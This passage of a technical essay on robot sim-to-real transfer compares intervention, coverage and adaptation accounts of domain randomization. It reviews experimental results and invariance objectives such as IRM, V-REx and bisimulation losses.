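Recent systems still combine randomized dynamics with a history of observations. For example, *From Generated Human Videos to Physically Plausible Robot Trajectories* (2025) trains a humanoid robot to imitate movements from AI-generated videos. The simulator randomizes friction, mass, motor strength, controller gains and delay. Training begins with a "teacher" policy that receives the simulator's true parameters. A "student" policy then learns to imitate the teacher, using a window of recent readings from the robot's body in place of the parameters. The student controlled a real Unitree G1 humanoid without further training. This example shows current practice but doesn't test what the history contributes.

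Imitating an informed teacher differs slightly from learning to investigate. In the block example, the teacher is told the surface, so it pushes with 3 N or 9 N and never needs a test push. A student that minimizes its squared error against the teacher starts with 6 N, which fails on both surfaces. That failure reveals the surface, and the student succeeds in the remaining nine attempts. A policy trained directly on reward starts with 3 N and averages 9.5 successes out of ten. The difference is small here, but it could matter when a bad first action breaks something.

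### The intervention account's reply

A defender of the intervention account can reply that adaptation is also a form of invariance. The right push differs between the two surfaces, but the rule "start with 3 N and switch to 9 N if the block doesn't move" is the same on both.

We can make the reply precise by treating friction, μ, as part of the state. The simulator sets μ at the start of each episode and holds it constant, and the rule for what happens next, P(s′ | s, a, μ), is the same in every episode. Randomizing μ is then an intervention on an ancestor of the reward. The policy cannot observe μ, but it can infer it from how the block responded to earlier pushes. *BIFROST* (Deng and Hanna, 2026) uses a similar idea, training a network to give similar representations to histories that lead to equivalent outcomes in simulation and reality.

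However, the best rule from history to action is not completely invariant. After t steps, the probability of each value of μ is

$$p(\mu \mid h_t) \propto p(\mu) \prod_{i=0}^{t-1} P(s_{i+1} \mid s_i, a_i, \mu)$$

where $h_t$ is the history of states and actions. The product describes how the physical system responds, and it is the same function of the history and μ in every environment. The first factor, p(μ), is how often the simulator draws each value, which the designer chose. If 90% of the training surfaces were rough, the best policy would start with 9 N and average 9.9 successes, compared with 9.1 for a policy that started with 3 N. In this example one push settles the question, so the training frequencies affect only the first attempt. With noisier evidence, their influence would last longer.

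The reply also doesn't remove the need for coverage. Suppose the real surface has a μ of 0.5, so the block needs a push between 5 N and 7 N. A policy trained only on the other two surfaces will try 3 N, fail to move the block, and then overshoot with 9 N. Nothing in its training determines what it should do next. Training on many friction values between 0.2 and 0.8 would favor learning a more general rule.

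The reply does change what an invariance objective should require. An objective that made the policy represent its experience identically on slippery and rough surfaces would erase the information the policy needs to choose the right push. The objective should instead remove differences in the table's colour from the representation and preserve differences in how the block moved.

The three accounts lead to different predictions:

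| Question | Intervention | Coverage | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must randomization be realistic? | No, if the nuisance varies independently of the target and the policy learns to ignore it | Yes, training must include conditions close to the real ones | Appearance need not be, but training must include physical responses similar to the real ones |
| Does an explicit invariance objective help? | Yes, if a spurious correlation remains and its strength differs between environments | No particular reason to expect it | It can be harmful if it erases evidence about hidden parameters |
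| Does memory help? | Not for ignoring a nuisance when the current observation shows the state | Not if one memoryless policy works across the whole range | Yes, when the best action depends on a hidden value that the policy can infer |
| What if training never varied a factor? | The policy may rely on it | There is no guarantee if its real value is different | The policy has had no reason to learn to infer it |

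## Which randomized factors improve transfer, and do they need to look real?

The intervention and coverage accounts differ on whether randomized factors need to look real. Under the intervention account, they don't. Mozifian and colleagues, who trained their policy on unrealistic backgrounds, write that perturbations must "merely show variation along dimensions that also vary in the real world." Under the coverage account, a real table has to resemble some of the training tables, so training in a simulator full of garish patterns doesn't guarantee that a policy will work on a wooden table.

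Mozifian and colleagues extend their claim to physics, suggesting that even a friction coefficient too extreme for any real task would work. This is hard to defend, because training on two extreme surfaces did not prepare the block-pushing policy for one in between. Experiments are needed to determine whether randomized appearance has to look real.

### Randomizing one factor at a time

Most robot studies randomize many factors together, and even OpenAI's ablations on its robot hand mostly removed whole groups of them. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* tests five factors separately. The researchers took OpenVLA-OFT, an existing VLA model with a language network of seven billion parameters, and trained it to imitate 100 simulated demonstrations of each task. They varied these factors between demonstrations:

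- **Background:** wall and table textures from a library of 11,000.
- **Lighting:** the colour, type, brightness and position of the lights.
- **Distractors:** irrelevant objects on the table.
- **Camera position:** shifts of up to 1 cm.
- **Table height:** up to 3 cm higher or lower.

They then ran the policies on a real two-armed robot, without training on real data, in more than 10,000 trials. Each success rate below comes from 260 real trials, or 520 for the cup task.

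| Randomized in training | Press a bell | Place a cup | Hit a block with a hammer | Stack two bowls | Pick up two bottles | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 2.7% | 5.4% | 0.0% | 26.2% | 1.5% | 7% |
| distractors | 3.1% | 6.9% | 0.0% | 27.3% | 4.6% | 8% |
| lighting | 12.3% | 8.6% | 4.6% | 31.5% | 7.3% | 13% |
| background | 11.5% | 10.2% | 2.7% | 40.4% | 12.3% | 15% |
| camera position | 23.5% | 17.5% | 4.6% | 42.3% | 16.2% | 21% |
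| table height | 36.9% | 24.8% | 6.5% | 49.6% | 15.4% | 27% |
| all five | 49.7% | 41.0% | 11.5% | 63.1% | 23.8% | 38% |

The paper also reports results for some combinations of three factors. For these combinations, its detailed counts for the bell task contradict its summary table, so the averages here exclude that task. On the other four tasks, randomizing table height alone averaged 24%. Adding camera position and background raised the average to 31%, and adding the remaining two factors raised it to 35%.

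The researchers conclude that spatial variation drives transfer and that varied appearance complements it. However, the largest gain in the results table came from randomizing table height in the bell task, which depends on reaching the right height. Table height isn't a nuisance the policy can ignore, because it changes the correct movement. If the real table is 2 cm lower than the only table in the simulator, an arm that repeats its trained movement stops 2 cm above the bell. A policy trained on random heights has to judge the height from the image and adjust to it, so the coverage and adaptation accounts explain the gain better than the intervention account.

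Moving the camera changes the image without changing where the arm has to go, so camera position is a nuisance variable in the strict sense. But the policy has to cope with it by judging relative positions, as with cropped images, rather than by ignoring a feature such as colour.

### What random backgrounds changed

The researchers also counted successes separately for each kind of change in the real scene. The unchanged scene had a white background, the same objects as in training and no distractors. Pooling their counts over the five tasks gives a more informative comparison:

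| Randomized in training | Unchanged scene | New backgrounds | Added distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| distractors | 13% | 6% | 9% |
| lighting | 22% | 11% | 6% |
| background | 23% | 17% | 8% |
| camera position | 34% | 17% | 13% |
| table height | 42% | 24% | 15% |
| all five | 51% | 38% | 25% |

Randomizing the table height raised success from 12% to 42%, even with a plain background and a clear table. Background changes and clutter therefore contributed little to most of the original policy's failures.

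However, random backgrounds had a specific effect that random heights did not. When the real background changed, policies trained without background randomization kept only 48–58% of their success rate in the unchanged scene, while the two trained with it kept 73% and 74%. Similarly, policies trained without distractors kept 29–37% of their success rate when distractors were added, while the two trained with them kept 67% and 50%. Some of the counts are small, but randomizing a nuisance seems to have made the policies less sensitive to that particular nuisance.

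Both accounts predict this, since the library of 11,000 textures may have included some that resembled the real tablecloths.

The ranking of the factors also depends on the task and the test. *VLK* (2026) trained a humanoid robot on rendered images and tested its walking in a simulator with varied lighting and camera settings. The robot succeeded 41% of the time when trained without randomization, 48% with random cameras, 87% with random lighting and 90% with both. Lighting mattered far more than the camera, the reverse of the order in the tabletop experiments. A factor matters if the policy is sensitive to it and it differs enough between training and deployment, and both conditions depend on more than the factor itself. *SynthRender and I-AsSET* (2026) reports gains from randomly coloured lights in detecting industrial objects, a task that involves no movement.

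### A background can identify a demonstration

The frequency of randomization also matters. When the simulator redrew the background at every step instead of once per episode, average real-world success rose from 15% to 21%. Redrawing the camera position at every step raised it from 21% to 27%, while redrawing the lighting made almost no difference (13% and 14%). Table height and distractors stayed fixed within each episode because changing them partway through would have disrupted the task.

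They suggest that constant changes direct the model's attention to the relevant objects. The small number of demonstrations may explain why. With 100 demonstrations and 11,000 textures, nearly every demonstration has its own background. The simulator chooses the texture independently of the bell's position, so with unlimited data the texture would carry no information about where the bell is. But here each texture appears with only one bell position, so the model can memorize that blue tiles go with reaching left. If the texture changes at every step, the same movement appears against dozens of textures, and memorizing them is much less useful.

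The results fit this explanation. Redrawing the background at every step raised success only slightly in the unchanged scene, from 23% to 26%, but raised it from 17% to 24% on new backgrounds. The policy therefore kept about 95% of its success rate when the background changed.

Reinforcement learning gives further reason to suspect memorization. With a different output format, the model retrained by imitation without randomization averaged 5.6% success on the real robot. Adding reinforcement learning, still in an unrandomized simulator, raised this to 33.4%, close to the 38% from randomizing all five factors during imitation. Combining reinforcement learning with randomization gave 42.8%. The policy trained by reinforcement learning without randomization also kept 71% of its success rate on new backgrounds, although it had never seen the background vary. Neither the intervention account nor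 the coverage account predicts this. Possibly, reinforcement learning exposed the policy to many more situations than 100 demonstrations could, so it relied less on the details of each one.

### Why independent draws are not enough

Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, analyse this problem mathematically. One example is a network that identifies animals in photos from fixed wildlife cameras. Each camera is a domain, a source of data with its own background. Some background features are useful for every camera, such as whether it is in a savanna or a forest, because elephants don't live in Guatemalan forests. Others are spurious, such as whether two or three trees are in view.

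In their linear model, each domain d has useful attributes $u_d$ and spurious attributes $s_d$, drawn independently of each other from a normal distribution with variance τ². The target is

$$y = a \cdot x_{\text{obj}} + b \cdot u_d + \varepsilon$$

where $x_{\text{obj}}$ describes the object itself, a and b are lists of weights, and ε is noise. The model observes $x_{\text{obj}}$ directly but sees the domain's attributes only through features with added noise of variance σ². The ratio γ² = τ²/σ² measures how much domains differ compared with examples from the same domain.

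Across all possible domains, the spurious features carry no information about y, but training includes only D domains. If D is small, the model can recognize each domain by its spurious features and learn which useful attributes go with it. For example, it might recognize a camera by the three trees in its view and learn that elephants pass there. Removing this shortcut requires more cameras, not just more photos from the same ones.

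Gao and colleagues measure excess error, the amount by which a model's average error on all domains exceeds that of the best linear model. They assume unlimited data from each training domain. A model trained with every domain-dependent feature randomized, useful ones included, has an expected excess error of

$$C = \frac{\tau^2 \gamma^2 \lVert b \rVert^2}{1 + \gamma^2}$$

This error remains however many domains the training data contains, because the model has discarded useful information. Without augmentation, if D is less than the total number of domain-dependent features $p_{\text{dom}}$, the expected excess error is at least

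$$C\left(1 - \frac{D}{p_{\text{dom}}}\right)$$

Generic edits such as flips don't improve this bound. Targeted augmentation randomizes the spurious features and preserves the useful ones. With it, excess error shrinks roughly as (log D)/D once D is large compared with the number of useful features alone.

For example, suppose there are 5 useful features, 500 spurious features and 200 training domains, and γ² is 10. Without augmentation, the excess error is at least 60% of C. With targeted augmentation, it is at most about 6% of C.

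In the robot experiment, each demonstration with its own background is like a domain, and 100 domains are few compared with the many ways textures can differ. A VLA model isn't a linear regression, so the theorem doesn't give numbers for it, but it shows how a model can learn to use a nuisance variable the simulator set independently.

Gao and colleagues then tested targeted augmentation on real data. For the wildlife photos, they pasted each animal onto backgrounds from cameras that had photographed the same species, which roughly preserved the habitat. For birdsong recordings, they mixed calls only with background sound from the same region. Scores are F1 averaged over species, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. All tests used cameras or microphones absent from training.

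| Training | Wildlife photos | Birdsong |
|---|---|---|
| no augmentation | 30.2 | 27.8 |
| best of the other methods | 33.3 | 31.8 |
| backgrounds from anywhere | 34.7 | 33.7 |
| backgrounds from suitable habitats | 36.5 | 37.8 |

In a third task, detecting tumours in tissue from new hospitals, randomizing the stain colour gave 90.5% accuracy, compared with 75.3% for the best alternative.

Backgrounds from anywhere still worked much better than no augmentation, so removing useful information did less harm than the theorem might suggest, but preserving the habitat worked better in both tasks. The same distinction applies to table height, which varies between episodes and is useful to the policy. A simulator that raises the table and changes the demonstrated movement to match preserves the relation between them. Distorting the image so that the table only looks higher, without changing the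 movement, would teach the policy to ignore table height.

### Evidence on realistic images

Training on unrealistic textures can change which features an image-recognition network uses. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs Are Biased Towards Texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019) repainted photos from the large labelled collection ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which kept the objects' shapes but replaced their textures with irrelevant ones. They then tested networks on images with conflicting cues, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. A network trained on ordinary photos classified by shape in 22% of its decisions between the two cues, compared with 81% for a network trained on the repainted images. This supports the intervention account, because the repainted images don't look like ordinary photos. However, the network trained only on repainted images was less accurate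 on ordinary photos than the one trained on them, so its greater use of shape, the intended feature, did not make up for the difference in appearance.

The robot experiments give stronger evidence that realism matters. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* randomized all five factors and changed only the quality of the rendering. With a basic renderer, the policies averaged 15% success on the real robot. Ray tracing, which follows the paths of light to produce realistic shadows and reflections, raised this to 30%, and tracing more light paths with less image noise raised it to 38%. The paper calls the last improvement marginal, but on the cup task success rose from 23% to 41%.

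These results contradict the strong claim that realism does not matter as long as the nuisances vary. A defender of the intervention account can reply that rendering style is itself a nuisance, and that the policy could learn to depend on it because it never varied within a training set. Training on a mix of renderers, including unrealistic ones, would test this reply. Ray tracing may also have helped by adding realistic shadows, which show where an object touches the table.

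Unrealistic physics reduced success less than unrealistic images did. When the researchers reduced gravity from 9.81 to 0.05 m/s², nearly eliminated friction and made objects bouncier, average success fell from 38% to 30%. This doesn't test Mozifian and colleagues' suggestion about extreme friction, because the altered physics stayed the same throughout training. The result also may not apply to other kinds of policy, since this one imitates demonstrated joint angles rather than learning forces by trial and error.

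Xue, He and colleagues (2025), in *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer*, varied both the realism and the number of textures. They trained a humanoid robot to open doors in simulation. The realistic materials imitated how real surfaces reflect light, and the random lighting came from 5,233 surrounding scenes. The figures below are averages over three kinds of door:

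| Textures in training | Fixed lighting | Random lighting |
|---|---|---|
| plain grey | 12% | not tested |
| random solid colours | not tested | 68% |
| a tenth of the realistic materials | 62% | 78% |
| all the realistic materials | 69% | 84% |

Solid colours and random lights achieved most of the improvement, although few real doors and walls are perfectly uniform in colour. Replacing the colours with a small set of realistic materials added 10 points, and using all the materials added another 6. Variation therefore mattered most here, and realism added to it, although some of the 10 points may come from a wider range of variation, since the materials differ in grain, pattern and shine as well as colour. The tests also seem to have used held-out realistic textures in simulation, which would favour the policies trained on realistic materials.

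*RoboRender* (Huang, Ai and colleagues, 2026) replaces the simulator's images with generated video. A video model received the depth of each point in a simulated scene, the image of the robot and a written description. It produced photorealistic video of the same movements, so the recorded actions still matched the footage. Over eight real tasks with ten trials each, policies succeeded 10% of the time after training on plain simulated images, 20% with random object textures and lighting, and 71% with generated video.

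Realism explains only part of that difference, because the videos also contained new backgrounds and, for some tasks, added clutter. In four pick-and-place tasks with the same type of arm, the success rates were 20%, 33% and 68% with clutter on the real table, and 48%, 70% and 80% without it. Without clutter, generated video succeeded in 32 of 40 trials and random textures in 28, a difference that could easily be chance.

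The result was clearer for opening a fridge and a drawer, where policies trained on random textures failed in all 20 trials and those trained on generated video succeeded in 16. Huang and colleagues suggest that the robot needs fine visual detail to distinguish a handle from a door of the same colour. Policies trained on videos that two other models generated from the same simulated movements succeeded in 0% and 15% of trials, so image quality probably mattered.

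But realistic images alone were not enough. When Huang and colleagues used half of the simulated movements and generated one video of each, the policies never opened the fridge or the drawer. With equally realistic videos, they succeeded 45% of the time when there were 1.5 videos per movement on average, and 65% when there were two. As with backgrounds that stay fixed for an episode, a single video per movement lets the policy associate the movement with one appearance.

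The most dramatic result in favour of realism is the hardest to interpret. In *GS-Playground*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to grasp a block in a photorealistic simulator, and it succeeded in 18 of 20 real trials. Policies trained the same way in three less realistic simulators each failed all 20 trials. All four versions randomized the camera's pose and the brightness, contrast and exposure of the image. However, Jia and colleagues had reconstructed the photorealistic scene from the real one, so that policy trained on images of the place where they tested it. The intervention account also predicts that the other policies could fail, because their background never varied. The experiment shows that training in a close copy of the deployment scene can work, and that randomizing brightness doesn't compensate for training in the wrong scene. It didn't test a wide range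 of unrealistic scenes, which might also have worked.

### An experiment that could separate the accounts

A better test would vary the realism and range of one factor, such as the surface of the table, independently. Every version of the training data would use the same movements, lights, camera positions, clutter and renderer. Half the versions would cover the table with synthetic patterns that no real table has, and half with photographs of real surfaces. Each half would include versions with 10, 100 and 1,000 surfaces, matched for how widely their colour, contrast and fineness of detail vary. The simulator would change the surface at every step so that no surface would identify a particular demonstration.

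The researchers would then test each policy on real tables that were not in the training data, and on real tablecloths printed with new synthetic patterns. If policies learn to ignore the surface, the two kinds of training should give increasingly similar results on both kinds of table as the number of training surfaces grows. If policies depend on the test surface resembling the training surfaces, each should do better on the kind it trained with, even with 1,000 training surfaces. The researchers could also change only the tablecloth and measure how much the policy's commands change.

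Such an experiment needs more trials than most robot studies use. Reliably distinguishing a 70% success rate from an 80% one takes about 290 trials per policy, compared with the 40 in Huang and colleagues' test without clutter. It is still feasible, because the comparison of the five factors used about 1,560 real trials per training condition.

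## Does an explicit invariance objective add anything to randomization?

Mozifian and colleagues claim that adding an invariance objective to domain randomization further improves transfer. At first sight, the objective looks redundant, because if the simulator draws the table's colour at random, a policy already gains nothing on average by using it.

The argument for adding an explicit invariance objective is that pooled training penalizes only bad outputs. A network can encode the table's colour in its inner layers and give it no weight in the last one. This does no harm on the training tables, but an unfamiliar colour may produce an encoding that the last layer was not trained to ignore. With few training environments, the network can also memorize which background goes with which movement. An invariance objective penalizes the encoding itself, so it might help in both cases. But it is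 computed only on the training environments, which limits what it can enforce elsewhere.

### When randomization rewards the nuisance

In contrastive learning, the obvious way of adding randomization actively encourages a network to keep the nuisance. Rabinovitz and colleagues studied a network that learns from simulated videos without labels or rewards. From one frame and the robot's action, it predicts an encoding of the next frame, and it must then pick out the true next frame from a batch of candidates. The loss for video i is

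$$-\log \frac{h(\hat{z}_i, y_i)}{\sum_{j} h(\hat{z}_i, y_j)}$$

where $\hat{z}_i$ is the prediction, $y_i$ is the encoding of the true next frame, the other $y_j$ are the encodings of frames from other videos, and h measures similarity.

Suppose the batch contains 64 videos, each with its own random textures. A network can find the right frame every time by encoding only the textures and ignoring the objects' positions. Adding more textures doesn't help, because each video still has its own.

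Rabinovitz and colleagues solve this by rendering the next frame again with new random textures. As before, x and e are the relevant and irrelevant properties of the scene, and e′ is a fresh draw of e:

$$-\log \frac{h\big(\hat{z}(x_i, e_i),\, y(x_i, e'_i)\big)}{\sum_{j} h\big(\hat{z}(x_i, e_i),\, y(x_j, e'_j)\big)}$$

A network that encodes only textures now picks the right frame once in 64 attempts. Giving all the candidates the same textures would also remove the texture cue, but the simulator would have to render many scenes for every set of textures.

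The paper proves that, if the network processes x and e separately and the target doesn't depend on e, one of the best solutions gives e no weight. The proof doesn't rule out other solutions that fit the training data equally well. The proof also applies to ordinary domain randomization whenever the label is independent of the nuisance, so the method is closer to a better-placed intervention than to an extra penalty.

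The method also worked on a real Panda arm, which had to push a cube to the position shown in a goal image using features learned entirely in simulation. The cube's average final distance from the target position fell from 15.3 to 7.6 cm when the goal image was a real photo, and from 10.0 to 3.5 cm when it was simulated. If each method had 16 runs with the photo and 21 with the simulated image, these differences are about 2.5 and 4.4 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The new method did train on an extra rendering of each scene, but extra textures alone would not have removed the incentive to encode them.

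### The bisimulation loss and the risk-variance penalty

Mozifian and colleagues add their objectives to reinforcement learning, where the reward gives the network no reason to encode a random table. Their main method, IBIT, trains an encoder so that the distance between two encoded images matches the difference in how the task will go from there. For encodings $z_i$ and $z_j$, the loss is

$$J(\phi) = \Big( \lVert z_i - z_j \rVert_1 - |\hat{R}_i - \hat{R}_j| - \gamma\, W_2(\hat{P}_i, \hat{P}_j) \Big)^2$$

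Here $\hat{R}$ is the predicted reward, $\hat{P}$ is the predicted distribution of the next encoding, and $W_2$ measures the distance between two distributions. If two images show the same arm and mug on different tables, they have the same rewards and futures, so the loss pushes their encodings together. Computing the loss doesn't require knowing which environment an image came from.

The push can be weak. Suppose that the two encodings differ by δ only because of the tables. The next images will still show those tables, so the predicted next encodings also differ by δ. With the discount factor of 0.99 that the paper uses, the loss is

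$$(\delta - 0.99\,\delta)^2 = 0.0001\,\delta^2$$

Only δ = 0 brings this to zero, but a loss that penalized the difference directly would be δ², ten thousand times larger.

A second version, IBIT-REx, adds a penalty called V-REx, or risk extrapolation. It penalizes differences in the loss, or risk, between training environments:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{V-REx}} = \sum_{e=1}^{m} \mathcal{R}_e + \beta\, \mathrm{Var}(\mathcal{R}_1, \dots, \mathcal{R}_m)$$

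In IBIT-REx, the risks are errors in predicting rewards and next encodings. With β = 0, the formula reduces to pooled training. As β grows, the formula gives more weight to making the risks equal, relative to making them low.

The running example shows when this helps. Suppose the background matches the target's side in 95% of episodes in one training environment and 75% in another, while the position reading is correct 80% of the time in both. A policy that follows the background has error rates of 0.05 and 0.25, for a sum of 0.30 and a variance of 0.01. A policy that follows the reading has an error rate of 0.20 in both, for a sum of 0.40 and zero variance. Pooled training selects the first policy, but V-REx selects the second once β exceeds 10.

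If the background agreed with the side 85% of the time in both environments, its error rates would be equal and no value of β would help. The penalty can also count against the right feature. If dim light makes the position reading less accurate in one environment, a policy that correctly relies on the reading has unequal risks.

In Mozifian and colleagues' simulator, the background and table varied without any stated connection to the task, so V-REx had no obvious correlation to remove. But the simulator used only five environments at a time before drawing new ones, so a network could pick up accidental associations, which a penalty might discourage.

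### Sawyer and Jaco arms

The simulated experiments used a Sawyer arm for four tasks (reaching, button pressing, window opening and window closing) and a Jaco arm for reaching. Mozifian and colleagues compared their two methods with SAC, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm trained on randomized scenes, and DrQ, which adds random crops and shifts. They trained each method with ten random seeds and tested it on colours and textures absent from training.

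They report that the policies trained without an invariance objective overfitted to the training scenes and failed in new ones, while IBIT and IBIT-REx generalized on every task except opening the window. On that task, every method struggled to learn and none generalized reliably. Whether IBIT or IBIT-REx did better depended on the task and its settings.

A plot of the encodings supports their explanation. IBIT placed images of equivalent states close together even when they looked very different. DrQ did not, so its pooled training on randomized images had left the nuisance in the representation.

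The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of invariance, however. IBIT also trains its encoder to predict rewards and next states, which DrQ doesn't do, and that alone could improve the features. The published settings differ between tasks and are the ones that worked best for IBIT. A fair comparison would tune the baselines just as carefully and include a version of IBIT that keeps the prediction losses but drops the bisimulation loss.

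On the real Jaco arm, the best policy from each method made ten attempts to touch a target:

| Method | Successes |
|---|---|
| IBIT (bisimulation loss) | 8 of 10 |
| IBIT-REx (with the risk-variance penalty) | 7 of 10 |
| DrQ (no invariance objective) | 5 of 10 |

Ten attempts per policy are too few to establish a difference. If IBIT and DrQ were equally good, a gap at least as large as 8 against 5 would occur about 35% of the time (Fisher's exact test, two-sided). Reliably detecting a true difference between 80% and 50% would take about 39 attempts per policy. Even that would compare only two trained policies, and another training run could produce better or worse ones. These figures also show no sign that the V-REx penalty improved on the bisimulation loss.

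Mozifian and colleagues also found their methods hard to train. Results were sensitive to the settings, and V-REx made training volatile, probably because its penalties were large early on. An untrained policy has high risks that differ across environments, so the penalty is strongest before the policy is useful.

### Making one policy optimal in every domain

An objective can require the same action rule to be the best one in every training domain, instead of penalizing an encoding. *Invariant Policy Optimization* (Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar, 2020) adapts invariant risk minimization in this way. In one of its tasks, a simulated robot must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The keys are red in one training domain and green in the other.

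Their algorithm keeps a separate policy for each domain, but the robot acts on the average of the two. Training updates the red-key policy to improve the average policy's reward with red keys while the green-key policy stays fixed, and then does the reverse. This is a game, and it reaches an equilibrium when changing either policy alone would not increase the average policy's reward in that policy's domain. Under some technical conditions, the equilibria are exactly the policies that are optimal in both domains.

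The clearest results come from a control problem in which the distractors predict the state. The controller observes 20 numbers from which the state can be recovered, plus 1,000 distractors that are a different mixture of the same state in each domain. A controller that uses the distractors does well in training and badly in a new domain. The table shows the cost in new domains. Lower is better, and a controller that sees the state directly scores 32.1. The ranges cover two versions of the method.

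| Training domains | Pooled training | Pooled training, two-layer controller | Invariant policy optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.7 | 86.2 | 71.3–78.8 |
| 5 | 78.6 | 64.5 | 52.3–53.9 |
| 10 | 68.8 | 51.4 | 43.2–45.3 |

With the same data, the objective reduced the cost at every number of domains tested. Adding domains also helped, and pooled training with ten domains did slightly better than the objective with two. Giving the pooled controller a second layer achieved about two-thirds of the objective's gain at ten domains.

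The other results are weaker. With grey keys, which neither method had seen, the average reward was 0.85 for invariant policy optimization and 0.80 for pooled training. That difference is only about 1.3 standard errors, although invariant policy optimization varied much less between training runs. Sonar and colleagues suggest generating more key colours by domain randomization, but they didn't test whether pooled training on many colours would have solved the problem by itself.

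In a third task, a robot learned to open doors with hinge friction of 0 or 0.1 and was then tested at friction of 1.1 to 1.5. At the highest friction, it succeeded 81.0% of the time with the invariance objective and 78.2% without it. This gap is small given how much the five training runs varied. The movements differed more clearly. All five runs with the objective learned to hook the handle, while only one of the runs without it did so consistently.

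The invariance objective did no harm here, even though friction isn't a nuisance, because hooking works at every friction level. The strong push did too when there was a raised edge behind the block's mark. The method requires interventions that leave the best actions unchanged. All three tasks were simulated, and Sonar and colleagues left sim-to-real transfer to future work.

### The case against invariance penalties

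Some researchers doubt that these penalties find the right features, even in simple problems. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) analysed a model in which some features relate to the label the same way in every environment and others relate to it differently in each. They assumed unlimited data from each environment, so the failures they found come from the objective rather than from limited data.

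To illustrate the problem, suppose that the brightness of the table and the lamp both help to predict whether a mug is on the left in two training buildings. Each entry in the data table shows how far a feature lies above its midpoint, on average, when the mug is on the left. When the mug is on the right, the feature lies equally far below on average. The random variation around these averages is the same everywhere.

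| | Table | Lamp | Table + lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| training building A | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| training building B | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| new building | −2 | −2 | −4 |

Each feature's predictive power differs between the two training buildings, but their sum is equally predictive in both. A predictor based on the sum satisfies the constraint of invariant risk minimization, and V-REx doesn't penalize it either, because its risk is the same in both buildings. But it is wrong most of the time in the new building.

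In general, finding such a combination means solving one equation per environment, with one unknown for each unstable feature. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that, in the linear case, invariant risk minimization finds the right predictor if there are more environments than unstable features. Otherwise, it relies on unstable features, and some predictor that uses only those features even has a lower training loss than the right one. This fits the coloured digits, where colour was the only unstable feature and two environments were enough.

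In a randomized simulator, the theorem matters only for correlations that the designer has missed. Nobody knows how many there are, so the number of environments needed is also unknown.

Rosenfeld and colleagues prove a more worrying result for nonlinear networks. A network can behave almost exactly like the ideal invariant predictor on the training environments, incur almost no penalty, and still behave like ordinary pooled training in an environment that is different enough. If the correlations are reversed there, its accuracy is close to zero. This can happen because a nonlinear network can follow one rule near its training data and another elsewhere, while the penalty covers only the training data. The theorem shows that such a network exists, not that training would produce it, but it means invariance penalties cannot replace coverage. The paper extends all its results to related objectives,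 including penalties on the variance of the risks.

The practical version of invariant risk minimization has further problems, because a network can satisfy its gradient penalty in many ways. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* shows that this version can miss natural invariances in very simple problems and generalize worse than pooled training. It is also extremely fragile on finite samples. Even when it finds the right invariances, it can choose a suboptimal predictor, because the loss itself may differ between environments.

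The choice of optimization method matters as well. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) reports test losses on a variant of the coloured digits. Pooled training scored 0.73, and invariant risk minimization scored 0.69 with one method of enforcing its constraint and 0.47 with another. A classifier that always predicts 50% scores 0.69, so the penalty had probably made the network ignore the image. The paper's own invariance objective scored 0.29, close to the 0.24 of a reference model, so the failures of one penalty don't imply that others will fail.

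*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) raised a more practical objection. It compared pooled training with specialized methods on several image datasets and found that, with careful tuning, pooled training was about as accurate on average as the best of them. Invariance penalties are particularly hard to tune. On the coloured digits, for example, pooled training was more accurate than invariant risk minimization in the training environments, so choosing the penalty's strength by accuracy on held-out images from those environments would mean choosing no penalty. Tuning it properly requires an environment in which the shortcut fails, and a designer who has one could simply train on it.

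Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, questioned the goal of relying only on causal features. In 16 prediction tasks on tabular data, from areas such as health and employment, models that used all available features were more accurate in new domains than models restricted to causal ones. This is compatible with the theory, because discarding a non-causal feature helps only if its relation to the target weakens a lot or reverses. That can easily happen when a robot that has linked movements to particular backgrounds is moved to a new kitchen, so the tabular results don't settle the question for robots. But they do show that a policy can perform worse if it ignores everything non-causal.

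Control adds another difficulty because each action changes what the policy sees next. Bica, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2023), in *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies*, found that adding the penalty from invariant risk minimization directly to existing imitation-learning methods was generally not good enough. Their method learns two independent representations, one of the features that the demonstrator responds to and one of the noise specific to each environment. Some more recent robot methods also shape the representation directly.

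### Aligning simulated and real histories

Deng and Hanna's method, BIFROST, treats the simulator and reality as two environments and aligns them directly, which requires data from the real robot. For their manipulation tasks, they recorded 200 movements of a low-cost arm under human control. They set the simulator to the same starting positions and replayed the same actions, which gave about 6,000 pairs of simulated and real segments.

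An encoder with memory learns from these pairs. Its three loss terms train it to predict the real reward, predict its own next encoding, and give each pair similar predicted futures. The encoder then stays fixed while a policy learns by trial and error in the simulator. Deng and Hanna call the transfer "zero-shot" because the policy gets no further training on the robot, but the encoder has already learned from real images.

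The table shows the real arm's results on two tasks, averaged over three training runs. In one, the arm had to push a T-shaped block into place, and in the other, it had to match a pose shown in an image.

| Method | Real data? | Block in place | Average joint error |
|---|---|---|---|
| direct transfer from the simulator | no | 18% | 10.4° |
| training on real data only | yes | 25% | 9.2° |
| imitation of pooled simulated and real demonstrations | yes | 33% | 9.2° |
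| offline reinforcement learning on pooled data | yes | 28% | 11.8° |
| separate adaptation of images and dynamics | yes | 42% | 8.2° |
| BIFROST | yes | 50% | 7.6° |

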